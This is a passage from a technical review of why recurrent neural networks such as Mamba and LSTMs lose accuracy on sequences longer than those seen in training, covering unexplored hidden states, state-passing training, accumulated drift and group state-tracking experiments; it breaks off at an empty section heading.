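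The comparison models were trained only on the final arrangement, while the training for Lee's own model included the correct effect of each symbol on its internal state and rules such as how many repetitions of a symbol return the objects to their starting order. Lee's model is also built to combine the symbols' effects in sequence and select the nearest valid arrangement at the end. Its success shows that a network with this structure and supervision can remain accurate over a million steps, but not that it discovered the rule from the sequences. Lee has released the data generator and the settings for the comparison models, but not the core of the successful model, so other researchers cannot repeat the main result or examine how the model works.

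### What a pass rules out

Each procedure gives a different kind of evidence when a network passes.

| Procedure | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Errors that are common in the new mix | Errors that are rare in both mixes |
| Searching | Errors that the search could reach in the time allowed | Errors hidden by a grouping that is too coarse |
| Withholding | A need to have seen the withheld pattern in training | Errors on other patterns, or on the same pattern in an untested state |

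The procedures also differ in how well they detect stored answers. A network that had stored the answer to every string at the trained lengths would pass any reweighted test at those lengths, and a search restricted to them would find no errors. Withholding some strings from training can expose this because the network never receives their answers. Storage is less of a concern with strings as long as those in the flip-flop task, since almost every test string is new.

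If a pattern is withheld from training, the test should include that pattern in every relevant state. For example, if a parity network tracks both the parity and the latest symbol, training without 11 omits two steps. The network never reads a 1 right after another 1 when the number of 1s so far is odd, as in 11, or when it is even, as at the end of 1011. It could get the first step right and the second wrong, so a test that used only the string 11 would miss the error.

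## When accuracy falls with length: hidden states never seen in training

A longer sequence can push a network's hidden state to values that never occurred in training, even when every added input is of a familiar kind. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The ten-thousandth token of a document comes from much the same vocabulary as the thousandth, but by then the model has computed its hidden state from ten times as much text.

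An affine recurrence with a state of one number shows how this can happen. Suppose the state starts at 0, and at each step the network multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$ and adds an input that is always 1:

$$h_t = \alpha h_{t-1} + 1, \qquad h_t = \frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the state comes within 1 percent of its limit of 100 after about 460 steps, so training on 2,048 steps covers nearly every value the state will take. If $\alpha$ is 0.9999, the state is 1,852 at step 2,048 and 5,592 at step 8,192. Any part of the network that uses this state then receives a value about three times as large as any in training, although the input has not changed.

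### The unexplored states hypothesis

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that recurrent language models fail on long texts because they reach hidden states never seen in training. Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the distribution of the hidden state $h_t$ over many texts. Their argument has five steps.

1. The output at step $t$ depends only on the current input and the state.
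2. In ordinary text, the distribution of single tokens hardly changes with position after the first few. If performance changes with position, the state is the likely cause.
3. Training on sequences of length $T$, always from a state of zeros, exposes the network only to the distributions $\mathcal{D}_0$ to $\mathcal{D}_{T-1}$.
4. If $\mathcal{D}_t$ keeps changing after $T$, the network has to work with states on which it has had no training. It may still handle them, but nothing in training ensures this.
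5. A network that trains for long enough overfits to the states it does encounter and gets worse on the others.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu define a network's attainable states as those it would reach if it kept reading indefinitely. The unexplored states hypothesis is that length generalisation fails when training covers only some of the distributions of attainable states. If this is right, exposing the network to the missing states during training should fix the failure, even if no training sequence is long. The hypothesis also fits the parity networks whose hidden states form the same few clusters at every length, since short strings can reach all of those clusters.

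In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a related account. They trace Mamba's failure on longer sequences to state dynamics outside the training distribution, particularly to the matrix that carries the state from one step to the next.

### Perplexity by position and Effective Remembrance

To find where a language model starts to fail, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measure its perplexity separately at each position. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Then

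$$\text{Perplexity}(t) = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}\,[-\log q(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1})]\big)$$

where the average is over test texts. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one text and 1/8 in another, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. By their definition, a model generalises up to a given length if its perplexity never rises above the lowest value it reached within the training length.

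Their second measurement, Effective Remembrance, is how much a prediction changes when the model does not see the early tokens. The model predicts the token after position $T$ twice, once from the whole text and once from a text that starts at position $t$:

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\big|\,q(v \mid x_0,\ldots,x_T) - q(v \mid x_t,\ldots,x_T)\,\big|$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model that has read only the last page of a book gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1. If it gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after reading the whole book, the probabilities differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and Effective Remembrance is half their sum, 0.1. If it gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 instead, the differences are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.8, and Effective Remembrance is 0.8.

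Whether a high value is a good sign depends on the text. If a password appears on the first page and must be repeated on the last, removing the first page should change the prediction. In ordinary prose, the next word depends mostly on recent text, so a high value for distant tokens suggests that they are interfering with the prediction.

### Failures in Mamba and gated linear attention

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained Mamba-2 and gated linear attention models from scratch with several training lengths. When the training sequences were too short, perplexity rose steeply beyond the training length. Larger models needed longer training sequences to avoid this rise.

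Long training runs also caused failures. The researchers trained a Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested it at several points during training. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a common rule of thumb, recommend about 1.7 billion training tokens for a model of this size. The model extrapolated well until it had trained on about 7.5 times that amount, and then began to fail. This fits the fifth step of the argument, because the range of training lengths stayed the same while the model had more time to adapt to it. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar adaptation outside language. Mamba networks trained to reconstruct images adapted their behavior to different sequence lengths, but these adaptations did not carry over to lengths outside the training range.

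The hidden states changed beyond the training length, as the hypothesis requires. In the released Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, the last position seen in training. Most of the change came from a few heads, which are parts of a layer's state that the model updates in parallel.

Effective Remembrance was high for the earliest tokens in models that failed. The largest Mamba-2 model, with 1.3 billion parameters, still depended heavily on the start of the text for its predictions at position 8,192. Goomba Lab's companion article, *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, reports that removing the first half of the text could change the prediction almost completely. The article suggests that a model whose state always starts at zero learns to use the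 first few tokens to move the state quickly away from zero, and overfits to those tokens.

In this measurement, the text left after removing the first 4,096 tokens is still twice the training length, so the model makes both predictions outside its trained range. General instability could make them differ even if the model had kept little information about the first tokens. A comparison with only the last 2,048 tokens is easier to interpret, because the model makes one of the two predictions at a length it was trained on.

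### Training from a different starting state

Researchers can test the hypothesis by changing the state that training sequences start from. In an affine network, a starting state $s$ adds a term to every later state, equal to $s$ multiplied by all the transition matrices up to that step. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training the released Mamba-2 models with four kinds of starting state. The table shows the results after 100 training steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training.

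| Intervention | Starting state during training | Result on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Independent random numbers with the same variance everywhere | Slight gain at 370 million parameters, failure at 780 million and 1.3 billion |
| Fitted noise | Random numbers matched to the mean and variance of each head's final states | Large gains at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
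| State passing | The final state from a different, unrelated sequence | All sizes generalise to 32,000 tokens |
| Truncated backpropagation through time | The final state from the preceding chunk of the same text | All sizes generalise to 32,000 tokens |

In truncated backpropagation through time, the model reads a long text in chunks. The state passes from one chunk to the next, but the error signal that adjusts the weights stops at the boundary. State passing is almost the same, but it shuffles the chunks and resets the state to zero 10 percent of the time so that the model still learns to begin a text. At test time, every model starts from a zero state.

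With 500 steps of further training, about 0.1 percent of the original amount, these interventions let models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens generalize to sequences of 128,000. State passing also worked for the original Mamba, which needed 1,000 steps, and for gated linear attention and RWKV-6, another affine language model.

The interventions worked better the closer their starting states were to those the model reaches on its own, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. Fitted noise matches the mean and variance of each head but ignores how the numbers within a head depend on each other. Its failure on the largest model suggests that these dependencies matter more as models grow. The growth of the state does not seem to be harmful in itself. After state passing, the 130-million-parameter model had a larger state than the original model at almost every position, but the state's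 size changed little beyond the training length.

Ordinary extra training does not appear to have the same effect. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) continued training the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on 500 million tokens, about twice as many as in 500 steps of state passing. The model still scored zero at finding one marked item in a 16,000-token text. The comparison with state passing is inexact because this control used a retrieval task rather than perplexity.

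Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that training on long sequences is not always necessary. However, state passing still exposes the model to long histories. Each batch starts from the final states of the previous batch, with one state in ten reset, so by the end of a sequence an average state reflects about ten sequences, or 20,000 tokens. The experiment shows that the error need not be backpropagated through a long text and that the text need not be coherent. It doesn't show that a model could handle long inputs without encountering the states they produce during training.

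### Steady perplexity without distant information

A model can keep its perplexity flat as sequences get longer by using only recent text. Goomba Lab therefore distinguishes length robustness, where performance doesn't decline beyond the training length, from length generalisation, where the model also uses connections between tokens separated by more than the training length.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Stuffed Mamba* that forgetting older tokens can make a model more robust on long texts. The state of Mamba-2 is a weighted sum of contributions from all earlier tokens, so they could subtract the contributions of tokens older than a chosen window. This reduced the rise in prediction error on long texts without further training, but the state no longer contained anything from before the window.

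The test data can also make distant text irrelevant. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) measured perplexity on sequences of 131,072 tokens drawn from the Pile, a large text collection. The median document in the Pile has only 438 tokens, so they joined shuffled documents end to end. Most of the text before a token in such a sequence comes from unrelated documents, and a model that forgot each document when it ended would predict almost as well as one that remembered them.

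Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used three tasks to test whether their models could use distant information.

The clearest evidence comes from passkey retrieval, where a model must repeat a five-digit number hidden in repetitive filler. A model that retains information only over its training length of 2,048 tokens cannot answer if the number is further back. The researchers trained Mamba-2 models on this task for 1,000 steps, using prompts of 2,048 tokens. With fitted noise as the starting state, the models solved prompts at least twice as long as they did after ordinary training, and the 780-million-parameter model was perfect at 256,000 tokens. The researchers didn't use state passing because a final state would already contain a revealed passkey. The result shows that a model can carry one number across a long gap, but the filler is easy to ignore and the model had been trained on the task.

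The questions in BABILong are about facts scattered through long text, which makes it closer to ordinary reading. State passing improved the 780-million-parameter model's scores when it saw only a few examples and when it trained on the task. Performance remained reasonable up to 256,000 tokens.

Copying is harder because the model must reproduce every token. The researchers trained models with 45 million parameters to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens, then tested them on sequences of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27 to 47 percent. The models therefore used information from further back than in training, but still got more than half the characters wrong.

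### Forgetting, learning rates and dropout

Chen and colleagues argue instead that Mamba-2 fails because its state is too large for its training length. If the state has room for every token in a training sequence, the model never has to learn to forget, and on longer texts the accumulated tokens interfere with each other.

In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads examined kept more than 99.7 percent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, while the recurrence with $\alpha = 0.9999$ would keep 44 percent. Most of the Mamba-2 models could retrieve a passkey from texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but did poorly beyond 16,000 even when the passkey was recent. Interference from old tokens could cause this failure on recent passkeys, but forgetting old tokens should not.

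The ability to forget also declined during training. As Chen and colleagues trained a model on sequences of 512 tokens, its passkey accuracy gradually rose within that length and fell beyond it. When they tried different state sizes, they found that the training length needed for robust forgetting grew in proportion to the size of the state.

The two explanations are compatible. States could keep changing after the training length because the model fails to forget, as in the example with $\alpha = 0.9999$, and state passing could work by teaching the model to forget. State passing reduced the influence of distant tokens on the model's predictions, which supports this account.

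They differ on the remedy. Chen and colleagues found that the 780-million-parameter model extrapolated poorly at every training length they tried below 128,000 tokens, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu extended it to 32,000 tokens using training sequences of 2,048. The two tests are not equivalent, because Chen and colleagues required stable predictions over a million tokens. The studies also disagree about the training length of the released models. Chen and colleagues give it as about 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, as well as Kamber and Parhi, give it as 2,048.

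Kamber and Parhi object that training length alone does not determine how a network extrapolates. They trained a linear recurrent network with 128 hidden units to predict the next value in a noisy sequence, using training lengths of 4, 8 and 16. With a state this large, all the best solutions respond identically to inputs within the training length but can respond in any way to earlier inputs. Starting from the same weights, runs with large enough learning rates ended in solutions that did worse on long sequences. The unexplored states hypothesis identifies the states a network wasn't trained on, but it doesn't predict what the network will do with them. The learning rate also mattered in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's experiments, where raising it more slowly at the start of training made extrapolation worse.

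Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero during training, can help without any change to the starting state. Vasylenko and colleagues applied it just before the first linear step of each Mamba-2 layer. After training on 500 million more tokens with dropout, the 1.3-billion-parameter model found the marked item every time in texts of 16,000 tokens. On the task of copying 300 tokens, a variant of dropout raised the share of correct characters from 46 to 58 percent. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, lowered that share to 43 percent.

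Dropout changes what enters the hidden state, so it may help by exposing the network to a wider range of states. But Vasylenko and colleagues also found that long training runs damage extrapolation in transformers, which have no recurrent state. Unexplored recurrent states therefore cannot be the only cause of overfitting to the training length. The next section describes an experiment that starts from an exact solution and challenges the hypothesis more directly.

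### Information lost at familiar lengths

Some failures on long texts come from the amount of information in the text rather than from exceeding the training length. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, tested a Falcon-Mamba model with 7 billion parameters that had trained on sequences of up to about 8,000 tokens. They gave it between 15 and 160 facts, each pairing a key with a value, and asked for the value that went with one key. They padded every prompt to 1,200 tokens. Accuracy was slightly above 80 percent with few facts and fell steeply as more were added. Since the length never changed, the drop came from the number of facts.

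On LongBench, a set of realistic tasks with long texts, Ben-Kish and colleagues split each text into chunks and had the model answer from the chunk that gave its most confident prediction. Scores rose by 14 to 51 percent across four recurrent models, most of which had trained on texts at least as long as those in the test. The models did better without most of the text, so a model that accepts a long input may still use it poorly.

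Accuracy can also fall with length for reasons other than unseen hidden states and limited capacity. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested whether two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could find a phone number in a list. The name came before the list, so the models needed to remember only one number, but accuracy still fell as the list grew. Adding a marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists.

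The cause is the gates that control how strongly each token changes the state. Each layer's gate depends only on the token's representation in that layer. Without the marker, it took nearly ten layers before the representation clearly distinguished the right entry. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it. When Yarden and colleagues increased the gate values for the number's ten digits, accuracy became nearly perfect.

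A fall in retrieval accuracy on longer texts therefore does not show that unfamiliar states caused it. A tester can keep the length fixed and vary the number of facts, as Ben-Kish and colleagues did, then keep the facts fixed and add filler.

### Mamba-3 and hybrid models

Perplexity rises much less with text length in Mamba-3 than in its predecessors. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the recurrence so that the state can rotate as well as shrink, which lets the model solve state-tracking tasks that Mamba-2 cannot. Kamber and Parhi ran released models from all three generations on texts up to 64 times their training length of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity rose in all six Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models, by orders of magnitude in three of them. In the four Mamba-3 models, it was only 8 to 12 percent higher over the second half of the text.

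The new recurrence may be only part of the reason. The Mamba-3 models trained on 100 billion tokens, a third as many as the earlier models, and longer training is known to damage extrapolation. They also trained on a different text collection. The test joined unrelated documents, so it cannot show whether Mamba-3 uses distant information.

The ranking of other recurrent layers depends on the task. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) tested networks on sequences with more noise between the relevant items than in training. Accuracy fell for every architecture, but it fell less for Gated DeltaNet than for Mamba-2, even though Gated DeltaNet had extrapolated poorly on parity.

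Developers seldom rely on extrapolation. Vasylenko and colleagues note that developers usually train a model on short texts and then on longer ones, so that the lengths people use fall within the trained range. Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, are harder to diagnose because their attention layers can also fail at new lengths. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu left these models to future work. One possible test is to replace the recurrent state partway through a long text with one from a shorter text, while leaving the attention layers' memory unchanged. If predictions of ordinary text improved, the recurrent state would be at least part of the problem.

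## When accuracy falls with length: small errors that add up

A network can also fail on long sequences because each update adds a small error to its hidden state. These errors are too small to change an answer within the training length, but over hundreds of further steps they can add up until the network mistakes one state for another.

### Counting brackets for a thousand steps

The simplest case is counting brackets, where each closing bracket must lower the count by exactly as much as each opening one raises it. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained networks with a single LSTM, ReLU or GRU cell to do this. The training data were 10,000 balanced strings of 2 to 50 brackets. After each bracket, the network had to report which brackets could come next, which depends only on whether the count was zero. A string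 was scored as correct only if every report was right.

The table gives averages over ten networks of each type. Many ReLU networks never learned the task, so the researchers trained 30 and kept the best ten.

| Cell | Correct at lengths 2–50 (new strings) | Correct at lengths 52–100 | First error in strings of length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | Step 917 |
| ReLU | 97.5% | 74.2% | Step 872 |
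| GRU | 100% | 92.5% | Step 473 |

Only one of the 30 networks got any of the 100 longest strings entirely right. It was a ReLU network, and it got four.

The LSTM's count may have been wrong before the first output error at step 917. The output depends only on whether the count is zero, so a count of 93 instead of 100 doesn't change it. The error appears when the last brackets close and the count returns towards zero.

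To see how each cell fails, El-Naggar and colleagues tested saved versions of the networks on strings that began with 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs failed shortly before step 1,000 because their counts reached zero too early. Most ReLU networks failed at step 1,000 because their counts were still above zero, although some ReLU networks' counts reached zero early. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing bracket. A GRU subtracts more when its count is high, so it cannot keep its upward and downward steps equal.

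A forget gate slightly below 1 would explain the LSTM's errors. Suppose the gate multiplies the count by $U = 0.9999$ at every step, and each bracket then adds or subtracts exactly 1. After $j$ opening and $j$ closing brackets, the count should be zero but is

$$-\frac{(1-U^j)^2}{1-U}$$

For 25 brackets of each kind, the deepest nesting possible in training, the error is −0.06, which the network can easily treat as zero. For 500 of each kind, the error is −24, and the count passes zero at about step 976. Making the nesting 20 times as deep makes the error nearly 400 times as large.

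An LSTM can avoid this leak if the gate's input is so large that the computer rounds the gate's value to exactly 1. The researchers found such saturated values in only a few networks. Longer training did not solve the problem either. LSTMs with a lower validation loss tended to make their first error later, but the loss fell more and more slowly as training went on.

In a follow-up, *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) worked out the exact conditions that a counter without gates must meet. At each step, their cell multiplies its state by $U$, then adds $a$ for an opening bracket or $b$ for a closing one. The state starts at zero and must be zero exactly when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

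1. After the string, the state is $Ua + b$. This must be zero, so $b = -Ua$.
2. After (()), the state is $(U+1)(U^2a + b)$. Substituting $b = -Ua$ gives $aU(U+1)(U-1)$, which must also be zero.
3. The value of $a$ cannot be 0, because one opening bracket would then leave the state at zero. If $U$ were 0, one closing bracket would do the same, and if $U$ were −1, two opening brackets would.
4. The only remaining possibility is $U = 1$, which makes $b = -a$.

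Trained cells came closer to these values as the training strings got longer, but did not reach them. In one version of the task, the cell had to classify the count as positive, zero or negative. Cells trained on strings of length 8 averaged 100 percent accuracy at that length, 94 percent at length 20 and 86 percent at length 50.

### Tracking the order of three cups

A count can grow without limit, but many tasks have a fixed number of states. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, swapping the last two then gives BCA, and swapping the first two again gives CBA. The network reads the moves one at a time and reports the current order after each. From ABC, swapping the last two cups and then the first two gives CAB instead of BCA, so the sequence of moves matters.

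The six rearrangements of three objects form a group called $S_3$. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. $S_4$ and $S_5$ are the corresponding groups for four and five objects. Parity corresponds to the group $C_2$, and counting modulo 6 to $C_6$. A finite automaton with one state per group element can solve each of these tasks, so a network needs only finitely many distinct hidden states to solve each task at every length.

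### Why an affine network cannot correct its state

Chung and colleagues prove in a few lines that an affine recurrence cannot both track such a task exactly and correct errors in its state.

Suppose the network represents each order $g$ of the cups by a vector $c_g$. Now consider a string of moves that always restores the original order, such as swapping the first two cups twice. Each update is affine, and a series of affine maps is itself affine, so the whole string acts on the hidden state as

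$$F(h) = Ah + b$$

An exact tracker must return every vector to itself, so $F(c_g) = c_g$ for every order. Subtracting this equation for one order from the same equation for another gives

$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$$

The matrix $A$ therefore leaves the difference between any two of these vectors unchanged. If an earlier error $\delta$ has moved the state from $c_g$ some way towards $c_{g'}$, then

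$$F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + A\delta = c_g + \delta$$

The error is exactly as large after the string as before it. Shrinking the error would also shrink the differences between the vectors, which the network needs to distinguish the orders.

The reason is easy to see when the state is a single number. An affine map is then a straight line on a graph of the new state against the old one. If the line maps two different values to themselves, it must map every value to itself, so it leaves any error in the state uncorrected.

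A tanh update can leave two values unchanged and be almost flat near both, so small errors around them shrink. For example, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ leaves 0.957 and −0.957 unchanged. If noise lowers 0.957 to 0.857, the next two updates give 0.937 and 0.954, so the error falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and then to less than 0.004.

By the theorem, an affine network cannot correct its errors, but it can still be accurate if it makes none. One example is the parity network that multiplies its state by 1 or −1.

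### How long a drifting network lasts

Trained networks are rarely exact, so Chung and colleagues also estimate how long an inexact one will last. If each step adds an average error $\bar\eta$ in a constant direction, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Let $M$ be the smallest distance between the vectors for two different states, as measured at the network's output layer, and let $\tau$ be the fraction of that distance at which states become confused. The network then fails at about step

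$$T \approx \frac{\tau M}{\|\bar\eta\|}$$

Suppose the vectors are 2 apart, the threshold is one half and the drift is 0.005 per step. The total error is 0.3 at step 60 and 0.5 at step 100, both harmless. At step 200 it reaches 1, which is halfway to the next vector, and the network begins to fail. A test at length 100 would not reveal the problem. The error grows this quickly because the drift is always in the same direction. If the errors were equally large but random in sign, the total would typically take about 40,000 steps to reach 1.

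To test this account, the researchers measured the spread of hidden states for the same cup order and divided it by the smallest distance between the average states for different orders. In affine networks, the step at which this ratio passed one half correlated strongly with the longest sequence the network could handle (0.87 on logarithmic scales). The networks failed later, when the ratio was close to 1, which would be step 400 in the example above.

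This correlation is weaker support for the theory than it appears. The output layer has to separate these same states, so almost anything that blurred them would produce a similar correlation. The researchers also had to run the networks on long sequences to measure the ratio, so it can be used to diagnose a failure but not to predict one from short tests.

In a more direct test, the researchers added a little random noise to the hidden state at step 20 to see whether the network would recover. They then compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same input. In the tanh network, the difference shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. In Mamba, it fell to about a quarter of its original size by step 60, but only because Mamba shrinks its whole state, including the differences between cup orders. In an affine network called the token-gated RNN, the difference had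 grown by a factor of 400 billion by step 500. That network still passed its accuracy test at that length because the distances between its states had grown too.

### Thirteen architectures tested to length 1,000

Chung and colleagues trained 13 kinds of recurrent network on parity, counting modulo 6 and $S_3$. They started with sequences of two symbols and raised the length to 60 as accuracy improved. They then tested lengths from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. For each network and task, they tried 81 combinations of settings and seeds and reported the best. The table shows the longest length at which accuracy was at least 90 percent, first for one layer and then for two. "Failed" means the network did not learn the task even at the trained lengths.

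| Network | Type | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | Failed / 60 | Failed / 60 | Failed / failed |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | Failed / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | Failed / 100 | Failed / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
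| Token-gated RNN | Affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | State-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | State-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Negative Mamba is a version of Mamba whose multipliers can be negative. Gated DeltaProduct extends Gated DeltaNet by updating the state several times for each symbol. The gate in the token-gated RNN depends only on the input, while the gate in the state-gated RNN also depends on the hidden state. The table omits Kimi Linear's recurrent layer, which scored the same as Gated DeltaNet on every task.

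At their best settings, both state-dependent networks reached the longest test length, 1,000, on every task with all three seeds. They may fail at greater lengths.

Several affine networks also reached length 1,000 on parity, but parity is a lenient test. It has only two states, which can be far apart, and each 1 in the input reverses the direction of an existing error without enlarging it. More states leave less room for error. Six states spaced evenly around a circle tolerate only half as much error as two.

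The other exception is the two-layer token-gated RNN, which reached a length of 1,000 on $S_3$. Its average over three seeds was 467, with a standard deviation of 462, which implies that one seed reached 1,000 and the other two only 200. An affine network can therefore stay accurate on long sequences in this task, but training did not reliably produce one.

Non-linearity alone is not enough. When the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU or with a function that takes the larger of two values, the network still reached 1,000 on $S_3$. When they instead rescaled the whole state to a fixed length at each step, it failed to learn the task. Rescaling is non-linear, but it multiplies nearly all directions by the same factor, so it cannot shrink errors while preserving the differences between states. The researchers trained each variant with only one group of settings and three seeds.

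### Whether other experiments agree

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, found the same pattern on $S_3$ with longer training sequences. They trained four networks at length 128 and tested them up to 512. A GRU and their own M²RNN, which applies tanh to a matrix-valued state, stayed at or above 99.5 percent accuracy throughout. Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then declined, while Gated DeltaNet never learned the task.

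Some of Gated DeltaNet's failures probably come from the limits of what one layer can represent, not from drift. For each symbol, one layer can reverse the state along only one direction, a change called a reflection. One reflection can represent a swap of two cups, but moving all three cups at once takes two, and Chung and colleagues included such moves among their inputs. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, used only swaps of neighbouring objects. On this version of $S_5$, a one-layer Gated DeltaNet trained on lengths up to 64 averaged 100 percent at length 128, even though the task has 120 states instead of six. Fujii and Yamakita also added a reflection to Mamba-3, which raised its accuracy at length 64 from chance to 100 percent. The modified model scored 99.6 percent at length 128 and declined on longer sequences.

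A network with a state-dependent recurrence can still lose accuracy on longer sequences. In an experiment on group tasks in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), an LSTM's accuracy fell from 99.9 percent at length 40 to 85.8 percent at length 1,000. The theorem of Chung and colleagues shows only that such a network can correct its errors, and training still has to find weights that do so.

An affine network can do well when the input repeatedly reveals part of the correct state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned $S_5$ into Python sessions in which commands shuffle five variables and occasional print statements show some of their values. They trained a DeltaNet that allows negative multipliers on sessions of up to 64 commands, with at most eight commands between print statements. It remained accurate beyond both limits with all five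 seeds. The print statements may have helped, because each one lets the network overwrite part of its state with a correct value, removing any error built up there.

Siems and colleagues argue that affine networks face a different difficulty when some of a program's steps are hidden. Suppose a program is in state 2 or state 3, with equal probability. At each step it has a 50 percent chance of moving to state 1, where it would stay, and a print statement then shows that it has not moved. The correct belief is still 50 percent for each of states 2 and 3. An affine network that stores these probabilities directly can erase the entry for state 1, but it cannot scale the other two back up, because the right scaling depends on the hidden state. The entries therefore halve at every step:

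$$\left(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) \to \left(0, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right) \to \left(0, \tfrac18, \tfrac18\right) \to \cdots$$

With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the probabilities become exactly zero after about 150 steps. A non-linear update could rescale them at each step. This argument concerns two natural ways of storing the probabilities. Siems and colleagues mention preliminary experiments comparing linear and non-linear networks on such tasks but do not report the results.

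Affine networks also did worse in experiments with images. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (Madan, Haresh and colleagues, 2026) used drawings of switches joined by arrows that set their order. Each unpressed switch moves a counter one step around a ring of three positions, and each pressed switch reverses the direction of later moves. These operations form the same group as the rearrangements of three cups. Several architectures received the same series of small views of each image and were trained with 2 to 10 switches. Only the non-linear recurrent networks remained accurate with 11 to 20 switches, while Transformers, Mamba and xLSTM did not.

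Slow drift is less likely to explain these failures, since the longest test had only twice as many switches as the training images. Madan and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts. Even a non-linear recurrent network failed on a visual parity task when it received the whole image at each step.

Non-linear recurrence may be more reliable on these tasks, but its main disadvantage is slower training. A computer can process many steps of an affine recurrence in parallel, but it normally has to compute those of a non-linear one in order. Mishra and colleagues therefore replaced only one recurrent layer in hybrid language models with a non-linear one. Training speed stayed within 6 percent of the original models', and scores on the LongBench reading tasks rose by up to 8 points. Those gains may come from better tracking, but the tasks do not measure it separately.

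### Removing the additive term

Some affine networks that collapse on long sequences contain a correct solution that another part of the network hides. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, studied a one-layer network with the update

$$h_t = R(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

where $R(x_t)$ is a product of reflections chosen by the input. Reflections can rearrange the state without changing its length, and with enough of them per symbol they can represent every task in the study. The additive term $b(x_t)$ is unnecessary for these tasks, so Howe could delete it without making any of them impossible.

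The network had to report the position of one object as the input moved it around. Howe trained it on sequences of length 32, with and without the additive term, and measured accuracy at position 512. For networks trained with the term, Howe also set the term to zero without retraining. The table gives median accuracy over five seeds for networks with the smallest number of reflections that can solve each task.

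| Task | Chance | Trained with the term | Trained without it | Term removed after training | Seeds above 90% after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| $S_4$ | 25% | 26% | 100% | 99% | 4 of 5 |
| $A_5$ (half of $S_5$) | 20% | 22% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| $S_5$ | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 5 of 5 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 33% | 33% | 34% | 34% | 2 of 5 |

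All of these networks were perfect at the training length. On longer sequences, the accuracy of those with the additive term fell to about the level of guessing, while the same architecture without it was accurate at 16 times the training length on four of the five tasks.

Removing the additive term after training repaired 18 of the 20 networks on those four tasks. Their reflections had therefore learned the correct automaton, and the term was disrupting it on long sequences. All 49 networks that had learned their task stayed accurate at length 32 without the term, contrary to Howe's prediction that they depended on it even at the trained lengths.

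Howe suggests that the additive term grows because training rewards confident answers. A longer hidden state vector produces more confident outputs, and only the additive term can lengthen it, since reflections cannot. The experiments do not test this interpretation separately.

The networks without the additive term are still linear, so they cannot correct errors. Their success fits the theorem of Chung and colleagues if the networks' reflections were so accurate that almost no error built up in 512 steps. Howe did not test longer sequences, where small errors might still appear.

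### A challenge to the state-coverage account

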